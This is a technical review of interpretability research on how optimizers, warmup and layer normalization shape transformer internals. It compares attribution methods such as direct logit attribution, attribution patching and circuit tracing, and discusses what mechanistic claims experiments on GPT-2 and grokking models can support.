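If a loss has a single minimum, warmup can only change how quickly training reaches it. A neural network's loss has many minima, so runs with and without warmup could end in different ones.

In Kosson and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, the effect of warmup on loss lasted after warmup ended. The model trained without warmup learned faster at first but then fell behind, and training it slightly longer did not close the gap. The two runs may not have found different kinds of solution, since the run without warmup might reach a similar function after much more training.

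There is some evidence of damage inside the network. In a small ResNet, Kosson and colleagues found that the lasting harm from large early updates correlated with the number of dead ReLUs. A dead ReLU receives a negative input for every example, so it always outputs zero and its incoming weights get no gradient. Using leaky ReLUs, which let some of a negative input through, reduced the harm. Kalra and Barkeshli saw a more extreme case with Adam, in which training failed and whole layers or residual blocks often output zero. GPT-2's smoother units don't die in quite the same way, so the ResNet result may not explain the gap in language models.

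These comparisons cover loss, accuracy, sharpness and changes in activations. They do not establish whether two language models with the same final loss, one trained with warmup and one without, make the same predictions or use similar attention heads. To find out, one could train several models of each kind with different random seeds, choose checkpoints with equal loss, and compare their predictions example by example. If predictions differ no more between the two groups than within each group, warmup probably has no specific effect on the function the models learn.

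### Adam and the coordinates of the residual stream

The choice of optimizer has left a clearer trace. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times as large as the others. This is surprising because rotating the stream and its matrices leaves the transformer's function unchanged, apart from small effects of normalization, so no individual coordinate should have a special role.

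Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why. A typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They summarized the pattern by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the entries divided by the square of their average square (for entries with a mean of zero). Randomly oriented features give a kurtosis of about 3. A vector with 999 entries of size 1 and one of size 20 has a kurtosis of about 82.

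Layer normalization did not cause the large coordinates, which remained when it was replaced with a version that treats all directions alike. Limited numerical precision was also an unlikely cause, because rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers reached the same loss as ordinary ones, and the kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3. Training therefore did not need the special coordinates, which seem to be a side effect.

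That left Adam as the most likely cause, because it rescales each weight separately. If the gradient is (2, 1), Adam's first step has the same size in both coordinates, so it points along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (2.24, 0), the first step points along the gradient. SGD takes the same step with either set of axes.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this on a language model with 12 million parameters. When they trained it with Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of its activations rose above 100. When they trained it to the same loss using SGD with momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps, the excess kurtosis stayed near zero. The two runs differed in more than their coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) gives a more specific test using OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that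 computes the running averages in rotated coordinates. OrthoAdam practically eliminated the large activations, so the cause must be that Adam's averages use the same coordinates as the weights.

Adam does train better in some coordinate systems than in others. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains worse when a random rotation mixes all of a network's weights, but that the harm is smaller when the rotation stays within each layer. Elhage and colleagues' rotations mixed only the coordinates of the residual stream, which may be why they did no harm.

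*S2D* (2026) calls the extreme size of such activations an optimization artifact and counteracts it to make networks easier to store at low precision. But Africa's experiment on Llama-2-7B suggested that a finished network may still depend on large values that training could have avoided.

#### Beyond the largest coordinates

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked for special coordinates more generally. They ran pairs of language models on the same 627 sentences and matched each coordinate of one model's residual stream with the most similar coordinate of the other's. On sentences that they had not used for matching, the paired coordinates had an average correlation of 0.27. After a random rotation of one model, the figure was 0.25. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs.

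A rotation chosen to make the coordinates agree did much better than the original axes, so most of what the models share is not lined up with single coordinates. In Pythia models trained from different seeds, the advantage of the original axes grew from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, so most of it is learned. De Varda and colleagues name Adam as a possible source but did not test this. Repeating the comparison with pairs of models trained with SGD or OrthoAdam would test it.

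### Low-rank weights

The optimizer can also affect the rank of a weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions it uses. Suppose a network uses two matrices U and V only through their product, W = UVᵀ. Rotating both in the same way changes U and V but not W. According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), when the initial weights are small, gradient descent favours a low-rank W in such models, but Adam does not. Adam scales each weight's step separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry that the low-rank effect depends on. Muon keeps the symmetry, but this does not guarantee a low-rank W.

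Weight decay can favour low rank for a different reason. If two numbers u and v have the product w, the smallest value of u² + v² is 2|w|, which occurs when u and v have equal magnitude. Penalising the squares of the factors therefore penalises the absolute value of their product. When a matrix W is the product of two matrices, the same penalty on the factors acts as a penalty on the sum of W's singular values, the amounts by which W stretches its independent directions. Singular values of 1 and 1 have a sum of 2, while 1.41 and 0 have a sum of only 1.41, although the sum of squares is 2 in both cases. For the same sum of squares, the penalty is thus smaller when W is concentrated in fewer directions.

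Attention heads use their query and key matrices through such a product when no rotary embedding comes between them, so the argument could apply there. But the argument is about the minimum of a penalized loss, and AdamW does not exactly minimize that loss because it shrinks the weights separately from its rescaled gradient step. The argument alone is therefore not enough to determine how much weight decay lowers the rank in a trained language model.

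### Optimizers, training recipes and the solution found

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed. When a network has many minima, the optimizer also influences which kind of solution training finds. They suggest choosing an optimizer partly for the kind of solution it favors, as researchers do when they choose an architecture.

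The evidence on Adam supports this for the weights and activations, but it is weaker for the learned function. Two networks can have very different kurtosis and still compute the same function, because rotating the residual stream changes the kurtosis but not the function. Rank is a stronger example, because if two optimizers reach products W of different rank, the layers containing them compute different maps.

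Changing the whole training recipe can change which layers a network relies on. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* compares ImageNet classifiers that share an architecture and training data but differ in training method. It resets one layer at a time to random weights and measures how much the network's decisions change. Improved training recipes and self-supervised training, which learns from images without labels, made early layers more important and left deeper layers underused. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, showed a different trend.

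The researchers call these results preliminary, and a training recipe includes much more than the optimizer. Resetting a layer, like other ablations, can also give later layers misleading inputs, so part of the difference between recipes could come from how robust those layers are to such inputs. Even so, a layer that matters little in one trained network may matter a great deal in another with the same architecture and data.

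## Attribution and weight reading when normalization is present

Ablating every part of a language model takes a separate run for each part, so researchers often save time by splitting the model's output into contributions from its parts or by reading the weights directly. Layer normalization complicates splitting the output, because the size of each part's contribution depends on all the others. A more general problem with reading the weights is that many different weight settings compute the same function.

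### Splitting the logits

Direct logit attribution uses the fact that the final residual stream vector r is a sum of the outputs of the embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs. If the unembedding matrix W_U acted on r directly, a component with output c would contribute W_U·c to the logits. The final normalization comes in between. Its centring and gain are linear and cause no difficulty, but its divisor σ depends on the whole sum. The usual shortcut is to freeze the LN scale, which means recording σ during the normal run and dividing every component by that same number:

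DLA(c) = W_U·(γ ⊙ (c − μ(c)))/σ(r)

These contributions add up exactly to the logits, apart from a constant that comes from the shift β.

The direct effect of a component is the change in the logits when it is missing from the final vector and the normalization computes a new σ:

DE(c) = W_U·LN(r) − W_U·LN(r − c)

A component can get most of the credit when the normalization scale is frozen, yet have no direct effect when it is deleted. Suppose the stream is (3, −3), with one component supplying (2, −2) and another supplying (1, −1). The standard deviation is 3, so normalization gives (1, −1), ignoring the gain and shift. With the scale frozen, the first component gets credit for (0.67, −0.67), or two thirds of each coordinate. But deleting it leaves (1, −1), which has a standard deviation of 1 and so still normalizes to (1, −1).

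Direct logit attribution is the right measure for finding where the vector the model used came from, and the direct effect for finding whether the logits would change if one component were missing from that vector. Unlike an ordinary ablation, neither measure includes the response of later layers. Direct effects are not additive. In the example, deleting either component alone changes nothing, but deleting both removes the whole signal.

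Direct logit attribution can also understate a neuron's effect. It assigns almost no effect to confidence neurons, although deleting one changes the logits through the normalization scale σ.

#### How large the difference is

Baroni and colleagues compared the two numbers for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile and looked at the logit of the correct next token. Their error measure divides the average difference by the average size of the direct effect:

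error = mean|DLA − DE| / mean|DE|

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| Fine-tuned, with normalization | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Without normalization | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The first two intervals overlap widely, so fine-tuning may not have made the error worse. The zero follows from the algebra because, with a fixed divisor, subtracting the result for r − c from the result for r leaves exactly the contribution of c.

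Removing one head barely changes σ, but it can still produce an error of 49% because the new divisor rescales the entire logit, as in self-repair. If the logit is 20 and the head contributes 0.4, a divisor that is 1% smaller restores about 0.2, so the attribution is about twice the direct effect.

The error is probably smaller when researchers attribute the difference between two logits, as they often do in the name task. If the two logits are 20 and 17, the rescaling acts on a difference of only 3. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so their 49% may overstate the error for logit differences.

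#### Contribution and necessity

Contribution and necessity may differ even more once later layers can respond. *reward-lens* (2026) studies reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers. It compares each layer's direct contribution to the score with the effect of corrupting that layer's output, using one pair of answers from each of six categories. Three of the six correlations were negative, and none exceeded 0.3. Late MLPs contributed most to the score directly, but corrupting early layers changed it most. This is plausible because early layers act mainly through later ones. With only one pair per category, the exact correlations are uncertain.

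Freezing the normalization scale also helps in ablations, because it separates the loss of a signal from the rescaling of everything else. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that zeroed four coordinates with very large values at the input to each full-attention layer of a 340-million-parameter model. Average accuracy on four tasks fell from 28.9% to 4.5%. With the divisor frozen at its value from before the deletion, accuracy fell only to 15.2%, so rescaling accounted for about 44% of the damage. On one task, accuracy fell from 30.5% to 2.3% with a recomputed divisor but only to 29.7% with the frozen one. Recomputing the divisor made the deletion's effect look larger here, whereas in self-repair it hides part of a component's effect.

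### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures the effect of a component by running the model on one prompt and inserting the component's activation from another. The prompts usually differ in one detail, such as a name. If a is the original activation, a + δ the inserted one and f the output of interest, such as a difference between two logits, the effect is

Δ = f(a + δ) − f(a)

This takes one run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

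Δ ≈ ∇f(a)·δ

It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes that f is nearly linear between a and a + δ.

Layer normalization breaks that assumption when a patch changes most of the residual stream. In the earlier example of the stream (3, −3), small changes do not affect the normalized vector, so the gradient is zero in every direction. The table shows the predicted and true changes in the first normalized coordinate for two patches.

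| Patched stream | True change | Gradient estimate | Estimate with frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, −6) | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| (−3, 3) | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Freezing the scale therefore helps when a patch turns the vector and hurts when the patch only lengthens it. *AtP* (2024) derives a similar rule for vectors with many dimensions. Freezing reduces the error if the patched vector has the same length as the original, and usually if it points in a very different direction. It mostly increases the error if the two vectors are close together.

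#### No improvement without normalization

Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, called layer normalization "a particularly thorny nonlinearity", so the method should work better in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with 480 prompts from the name task, pairing each with versions with the names in other orders. They patched the residual stream before every block, where attribution patching is known to do badly. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without normalization from the total for the fine-tuned control.

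The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so removing normalization did not help. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities, such as those in attention and the MLPs, must be the main limit. That is the most natural reading, but they tested only one small model on one task. Errors from different nonlinearities can also partly cancel, so removing one source may not reduce the total.

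#### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network:

Δ = ∇f·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the patched activation. If f(a) = a² and a patch changes a from 1 to 2, the true change in output is 3. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a change of 2. The second derivative is also 2, and the correction adds the missing 1.

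The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a single neuron's activation function, and the two were almost unrelated. Zhang and Wang list layer normalization among the parts of the later network that are usually close to linear, which fits Baroni and colleagues' result.

They compared the estimates with activation patching for 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step correction divides the patch into five smaller changes and corrects each one.

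| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot. On the factual tasks, even five steps barely helped. Many small steps should in principle recover the true effect of a smooth function, so these cases either need far more steps or have another source of error.

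The errors can change which heads a researcher includes in an explanation. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Attention is one source of these errors, because lowering one token's score gives more weight to the others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derived the resulting gradient for the score of token j:

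∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ·Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Here z is a logit, sₖ is the attention weight of token k, and gₖ is how much the logit would rise per unit of that weight. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and carry the same information. Then gⱼ = gₖ and the gradient is zero, although lowering both scores together would remove the information. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined.

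#### Freezing the scale during the backward pass

Several newer methods compute the gradient as if σ were constant. One of them, Edin and colleagues' GIM, also changes how the gradient passes through attention and multiplications. To see what each change contributed, they used GIM to rank the words of a text by importance, deleted the highest-ranked words and measured how much the prediction changed. A larger change means a better ranking. The table shows the scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

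| Model | GIM | GIM without frozen scales |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Freezing helped in most models, but Qwen-2.5 3B did better without it on five of the six datasets and equally well on the sixth.

Zhang and Wang found that GIM was worse than ordinary attribution patching for single components on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's name task, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. The two results are compatible because GIM estimates what happens when many interacting parts change together, while activation patching changes one part and lets the rest compensate. A frozen scale leaves out some of that compensation.

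Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, also froze the LN scale, along with the attention weights and part of each activation function. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching on the name task rose from 0.006 to 0.956. They made all these changes together, so freezing the LN scale may account for little of the improvement. Baroni and colleagues' result is a reason to suspect that the other changes mattered more.

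The accuracy of attribution patching is hard to predict, even for similar systems. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with activation patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. Checking some components by activation patching is therefore worthwhile in every new model.

### Many weight settings for one function

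Weight reading does not depend on a choice of prompts, but the weight values are partly arbitrary. Folding the LN gains into the next layer changes them without changing the function the network computes. Attention heads allow much larger changes of this kind.

A head turns each token's vector xⱼ into a value, averages the values using the attention weights αᵢⱼ, and writes the result to the stream through an output matrix:

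output = O·Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(Vxⱼ + b)

Now choose any invertible matrix Γ, and replace V with Γ⁻¹V, b with Γ⁻¹b and O with OΓ. The attention weights are ordinary numbers, so Γ⁻¹ can move out of the sum:

OΓ·Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(Γ⁻¹Vxⱼ + Γ⁻¹b) = OΓΓ⁻¹·Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(Vxⱼ + b) = O·Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(Vxⱼ + b)

Replacing an attention head's value matrix V with Γ⁻¹V and its output matrix O with OΓ, for any invertible matrix Γ, leaves the head's output the same for every input. For example, let V and O both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and let Γ have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new V has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The head's first internal dimension used to carry the first coordinate of the stream, and now it carries the first coordinate minus the second. Neither description of the head is more correct. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product of the value and output matrices can be identified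 from what the head does.

When several query heads share one value matrix, the same Γ has to go into each head's output matrix, according to *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026). The equality is exact in algebra, but rounding the new weights to limited precision can change the outputs slightly.

Queries and keys have a similar freedom. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the rule, which multiplies the query weights and bias by an invertible matrix A and those of the key by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse of its transpose. The score does not change:

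(Aq)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

Rotary embeddings restrict this freedom because they put a rotation between the query and the key, so the two factors cancel only if Aᵀ commutes with the rotation. They still cancel if the change multiplies all of a head's queries by one number and divides its keys by the same number, or if it rotates or scales within each rotary pair, but generally not if it mixes different pairs. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete description of such changes for standard transformers, including those with rotary embeddings.

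#### Gradient sizes are not safe either

The size of a weight's gradient also depends on how the weights are written. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied rankings of attention heads by the size of their gradients, which engineers use to decide which heads to delete. Dividing the query weights by c and multiplying the key weights by c changes the combined gradient size S to

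S² = c²·‖∇Q‖² + ‖∇K‖²/c²

where ∇Q and ∇K are the original gradients. If their sizes are 3 and 4, S is 5 at c = 1 and about 30 at c = 10. As long as these gradients are not zero, someone who chooses a suitable c for each head can produce any ranking of the heads without changing a single prediction.

Kim rescaled heads in trained text classifiers and confirmed that the predictions stayed the same. In 66 comparisons, the top three heads before and after rescaling typically had only one in common. The most extreme of 14 deletion tests used a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The rankings from two equivalent versions agreed on 18 of the 22 heads to delete, but accuracy after deletion was 50.9% with one ranking and 94.8% with the other.

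These rescalings were deliberate. In the eight public models that Kim checked, queries and keys were already nearly balanced, and rescaling by factors between 0.84 and 1.08 would have balanced them exactly. But even the mildest rescalings in the tests changed some rankings. Software that prepares models for low-precision storage often rescales weights in this way.

Attribution patching doesn't have this problem when it scores a head's whole value vector. Changing the basis turns the activation difference δ into Γ⁻¹δ and the gradient into Γᵀ∇f, so their product is still δᵀ∇f, although the scores for individual entries do change.

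| Reading | Same after an equivalent rewriting? |
|---|---|
| Effect of changing an input on the output | Yes |
| Attention pattern and complete output of a head | Yes, if the residual stream's coordinates stay fixed |
| Product of value and output matrices | Yes under a change of basis inside the head; after folding LN gains, only if the product includes the gains |
| Product of query and key matrices, without rotary embeddings | Same as for the value–output product |
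| Size of one matrix or of its gradient | No |
| Single entries, or the meaning of one value dimension | No |

A product of matrices still shows only what a head can pass on, not how often the head attends to anything or whether later layers use the result. Weights can stay large after they stop contributing, as the extra head in *Action Shaping* showed.

#### When single coordinates mean something

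A nonlinearity that acts on each entry separately makes individual entries meaningful. Rotating the hidden units of an MLP would change what its activation function does, so equivalent networks generally differ only in the order of these units or, with ReLU, in their scaling by positive numbers. So it makes sense to ask what a single MLP neuron responds to, even if the answer is complicated. Rotary embeddings similarly give meaning to pairs of query and key dimensions, because each pair turns at its own speed. Value dimensions have no entrywise nonlinearity between them and the output matrix.

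Layer normalization only slightly restricts the choice of basis for the residual stream. After the gains and centring are folded into the adjacent weights, normalization only divides the vector by its length (up to a constant), and rotation doesn't change that length. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) cautions more generally that normalization and nonlinear layers reduce the freedom that attention has in isolation.

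The optimizer can also favour particular coordinates, as Adam does in the residual stream. These coordinates are real regularities in the trained model and can help researchers find structure, but the learned function does not require them.

### Frozen scales in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing combines attribution with a simpler replacement for part of the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs of a language model with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features that are mostly inactive. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, in which the connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

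A(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) is the combined weight of the linear paths between the two.

Attention and normalization would make these paths nonlinear, so Ameisen and colleagues froze every attention pattern and every LN divisor at its value on the prompt. They also added an error term equal to the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's output. On that prompt, the replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original, and each feature's input is the sum of its incoming connections. A connection in the graph is therefore a contribution at a frozen scale, like a direct logit attribution, and it can be large even if deleting its source would change nothing.

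The exact match on the original prompt does not test this approximation, because the frozen values came from that prompt. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the replacement model and the original 18-layer model and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Over later layers, the directions gradually became less accurate, and the sizes of the changes sometimes became badly wrong.

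Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing LN divisors explain the errors in size. This is plausible, because a frozen divisor cannot correct for a longer vector. If a change doubles the stream, the next layer's input also doubles, its output may grow, and the following layer receives an even larger input. But the transcoders were imperfect and the attention patterns were also frozen, so the error of 0.4 does not measure the effect of normalization alone.

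Later papers still freeze the scales, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which does so with the circuit-tracer package, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which does so in a Gemma model that reads images and text. For some behaviors, frozen attention patterns may be a more serious limitation than frozen scales. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

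One could measure the error from frozen scales by repeating the comparison with the divisors recomputed after each change and everything else still frozen. One could also build attribution graphs for GPT-2 without normalization, where a frozen divisor is exact, and for the fine-tuned control. If the predicted sizes of the changes are much more accurate in the model without normalization, the frozen divisors probably cause the error. Baroni and colleagues left to future work whether circuit methods work better without normalization.

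## What mechanistic claims about a model can rest on

Suppose that researchers remove a component C from a model, train the model a little further and find that it still performs well. They may be tempted to conclude that the original model never used C, and that C was there only to help training. This mixes up four kinds of claim:

- Possibility: a network can produce the behavior without C.
- Non-use: this model, with its original weights, produces the behavior without C.
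- Learning: training needed C to find the behavior.
- Origin: C explains why the model has a certain structure.

The experiment supports only the possibility claim. One working example is enough to support that claim, even if the network was retrained or built by hand. A failed attempt proves much less, because a better training procedure might have succeeded.

A claim that a model does not use something is about the original weights, so it needs interventions on those weights, with controls for misleading inputs and backup components. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note that "mechanistic" can broadly cover any study of a model's internals, but its narrowest technical meaning requires a claim of causality. In that narrow sense, a mechanistic claim has to be about what the model uses.

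A learning claim needs training runs with and without C, each with its own well-tuned settings. Whether training needs C also depends on the alternatives. For example, language models need some control over their early training steps, but warmup is only one way to provide it.

The claim that C caused a structure to form needs evidence from runs that differ only in C, and the evidence must measure the structure itself rather than performance. Elhage and colleagues' models reached the same loss with and without unusually large coordinates in the residual stream, so comparing losses could not show where those coordinates came from. Comparing Adam with a version that works in rotated coordinates did show where they came from.

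### How the claim about layer normalization narrowed

Over two years, researchers became more careful about what they concluded from removing layer normalization. In 2024, the abstract of *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* presented the result as evidence that normalization layers "do not play a crucial role in transformer models" at inference. In July 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, they wrote only that it was not essential at inference for comparable performance in language modeling. In the 2026 conference version, they limited this claim to "these models" and added "Small" to the title.

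The July 2025 wording is about what the model uses, but the experiment tested whether a model could be retrained to work without normalization. Retraining changed the weights, so the retrained model's success doesn't show whether the original used normalization. The original GPT-2 does use it, because its confidence neurons work by changing σ.

The July wording also treats average loss as a measure of everything normalization does. The models without normalization had similar losses on ordinary text but were overconfident, and GPT-2 XL failed badly on a few texts with unfamiliar characters.

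The term "language modeling" covers many models that nobody had tested. In their conference slides, Baroni and colleagues concluded only that GPT-2 does not need layer normalization at inference.

| Claim about layer normalization | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 can work without it | Yes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, with a slightly higher loss |
| The original GPT-2 does not use it | No, because its confidence neurons act through σ |
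| Training GPT-2 requires it | No, because a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached the same validation loss with Derf, a squashing function |
| It explains why GPT-2 has confidence neurons | Plausible but untested |

One could test the last claim by looking for confidence neurons in a GPT-2 trained with Derf from the start. That model has no shared divisor for such neurons to act on, so if it develops as many as a GPT-2 trained with normalization, normalization is probably not why they exist.

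The narrower claim still depends on what counts as comparable performance. Baroni and colleagues list possible causes of the remaining gap in loss: the missing normalization, the disabled confidence neurons and the removal procedure itself. A smaller gap would strengthen the claim that GPT-2 can work without normalization, but the original model might still have used it.

### Simplified models as stand-ins

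A GPT-2 without normalization is easier to analyze than the original because direct logit attribution is exact and a component no longer affects nearly every later component by changing σ. In their forum post, Baroni and colleagues therefore offer their models as "drop-in replacements" for interpretability research.

Baroni and colleagues suggest that researchers can study the models as language models in their own right or as proxies for the original GPT-2 models. They advise caution with the second use because the models' internals are similar to those of the originals but not identical.

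Studying a GPT-2 without normalization in its own right needs little defence, because a mechanism found in it is a fact about a working language model. Using it as a proxy for the original also requires the original to have the same mechanism, and fine-tuning alone can change the internals. Confidence neurons write to directions that the unembedding maps nearly to zero, and fine-tuning reduced the number of these directions in GPT-2 Small and Medium. Baroni and colleagues saw no such change in GPT-2 XL.

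A simplified model can match the original's outputs on familiar text and still be a poor proxy for it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Each bracket had to be closed by its own type, so only "}" could close "{". The networks' first attention layer computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

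The researchers then simplified the second layer's queries and keys by keeping only the directions in which they varied most. With just four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail that the original needed for the new patterns.

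A simplified model can also be more accurate than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring token, the predictions stayed the same on most tests. But on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model did slightly better, so anyone who relied on the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

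They found similar differences in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but the match was no worse on more deeply nested Java. The largest difference came from a head that seems to copy names from earlier in the code. When the model had to repeat a name, simplifying this one head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

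Friedman and colleagues studied small models and did not retrain them after simplifying them. Baroni and colleagues did retrain theirs, which restores performance but may also change how the weights produce it. GPT-2 XL's failures on unfamiliar characters fit the same pattern. It is sensible to look for a mechanism in a model without normalization, then test it by intervening on the original GPT-2, using the kinds of text the claim is supposed to cover.

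### Does an explanation need the training history?

Confidence neurons keep their large weights in the models without normalization but no longer do anything. Someone who saw only the finished model might wrongly conclude that these neurons have a function.

Saphra (2023), in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, argues that this is a general risk. Some features of a network may have been useful earlier in training and then lost their function, much as the human tailbone did during evolution. Others may be side effects that never had a function. Interventions can help identify such features, but they can also put the network into unfamiliar states and create misleading patterns. Saphra therefore recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

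In one of Saphra's projects, for example, text classifiers trained with different random seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. The finished models alone could not show whether the clusters were separate endpoints of training or some runs were just slower than others. Checkpoints saved during training showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it over time, although some other models moved to a better cluster.

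The opposing view is that a causal account of how the finished model works does not need to mention its training, because a forward pass depends only on the weights and the input. If two training runs ended with identical weights, every intervention would have the same effect on both models, however different their histories.

Saphra agrees that causal claims require interventions and that some claims need no training history. The remaining, mostly practical disagreement is over how often researchers misread a finished model because they have not looked at its training.

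#### Grokking and cleanup

Grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones, is a good test case. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer without layer normalization to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

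The finished network adds numbers by rotation, as on a clock face. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score of

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

up to a weight for each frequency k. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. With k = 1, the correct answer, 2, scores 1 and the neighbouring answer, 3, scores 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. With k = 5, the answer 2 again scores 1, but 3 scores −0.87. Adding the two frequencies gives 2 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. The trained network used five frequencies.

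Nanda and colleagues worked this out from the finished weights and activations, then tested it with ablations. Neither step required the training history. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry these frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing.

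Two measures based on the finished algorithm show how it developed across earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies that the final network uses, so it falls as the rotation method develops. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures error on the training examples, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the frequencies.

| Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|
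| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorized the training examples and did not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized solution disappeared, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss fell suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs, the network changed how it solved the training examples without any visible change in its losses. The sudden improvement came during the last phase, cleanup, when the rotation method was already in place and the memorized solution was fading.

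Weight decay probably caused the networks to switch from memorization to the rotation method. The rotation method needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. This is a claim about learning. Weight decay is absent from the finished network, so no study of the final weights could have established the claim. It also depends on the amount of data, because with enough training pairs the training and test losses fell together, without a long delay.

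The finished network may also contain a leftover from training. Its embedding matrix has large entries at six frequencies, but later parts of the network make significant use of only five. Nanda and colleagues found this mismatch by examining the finished network, but finding out whether the network once used the sixth frequency would require checkpoints from earlier in training.

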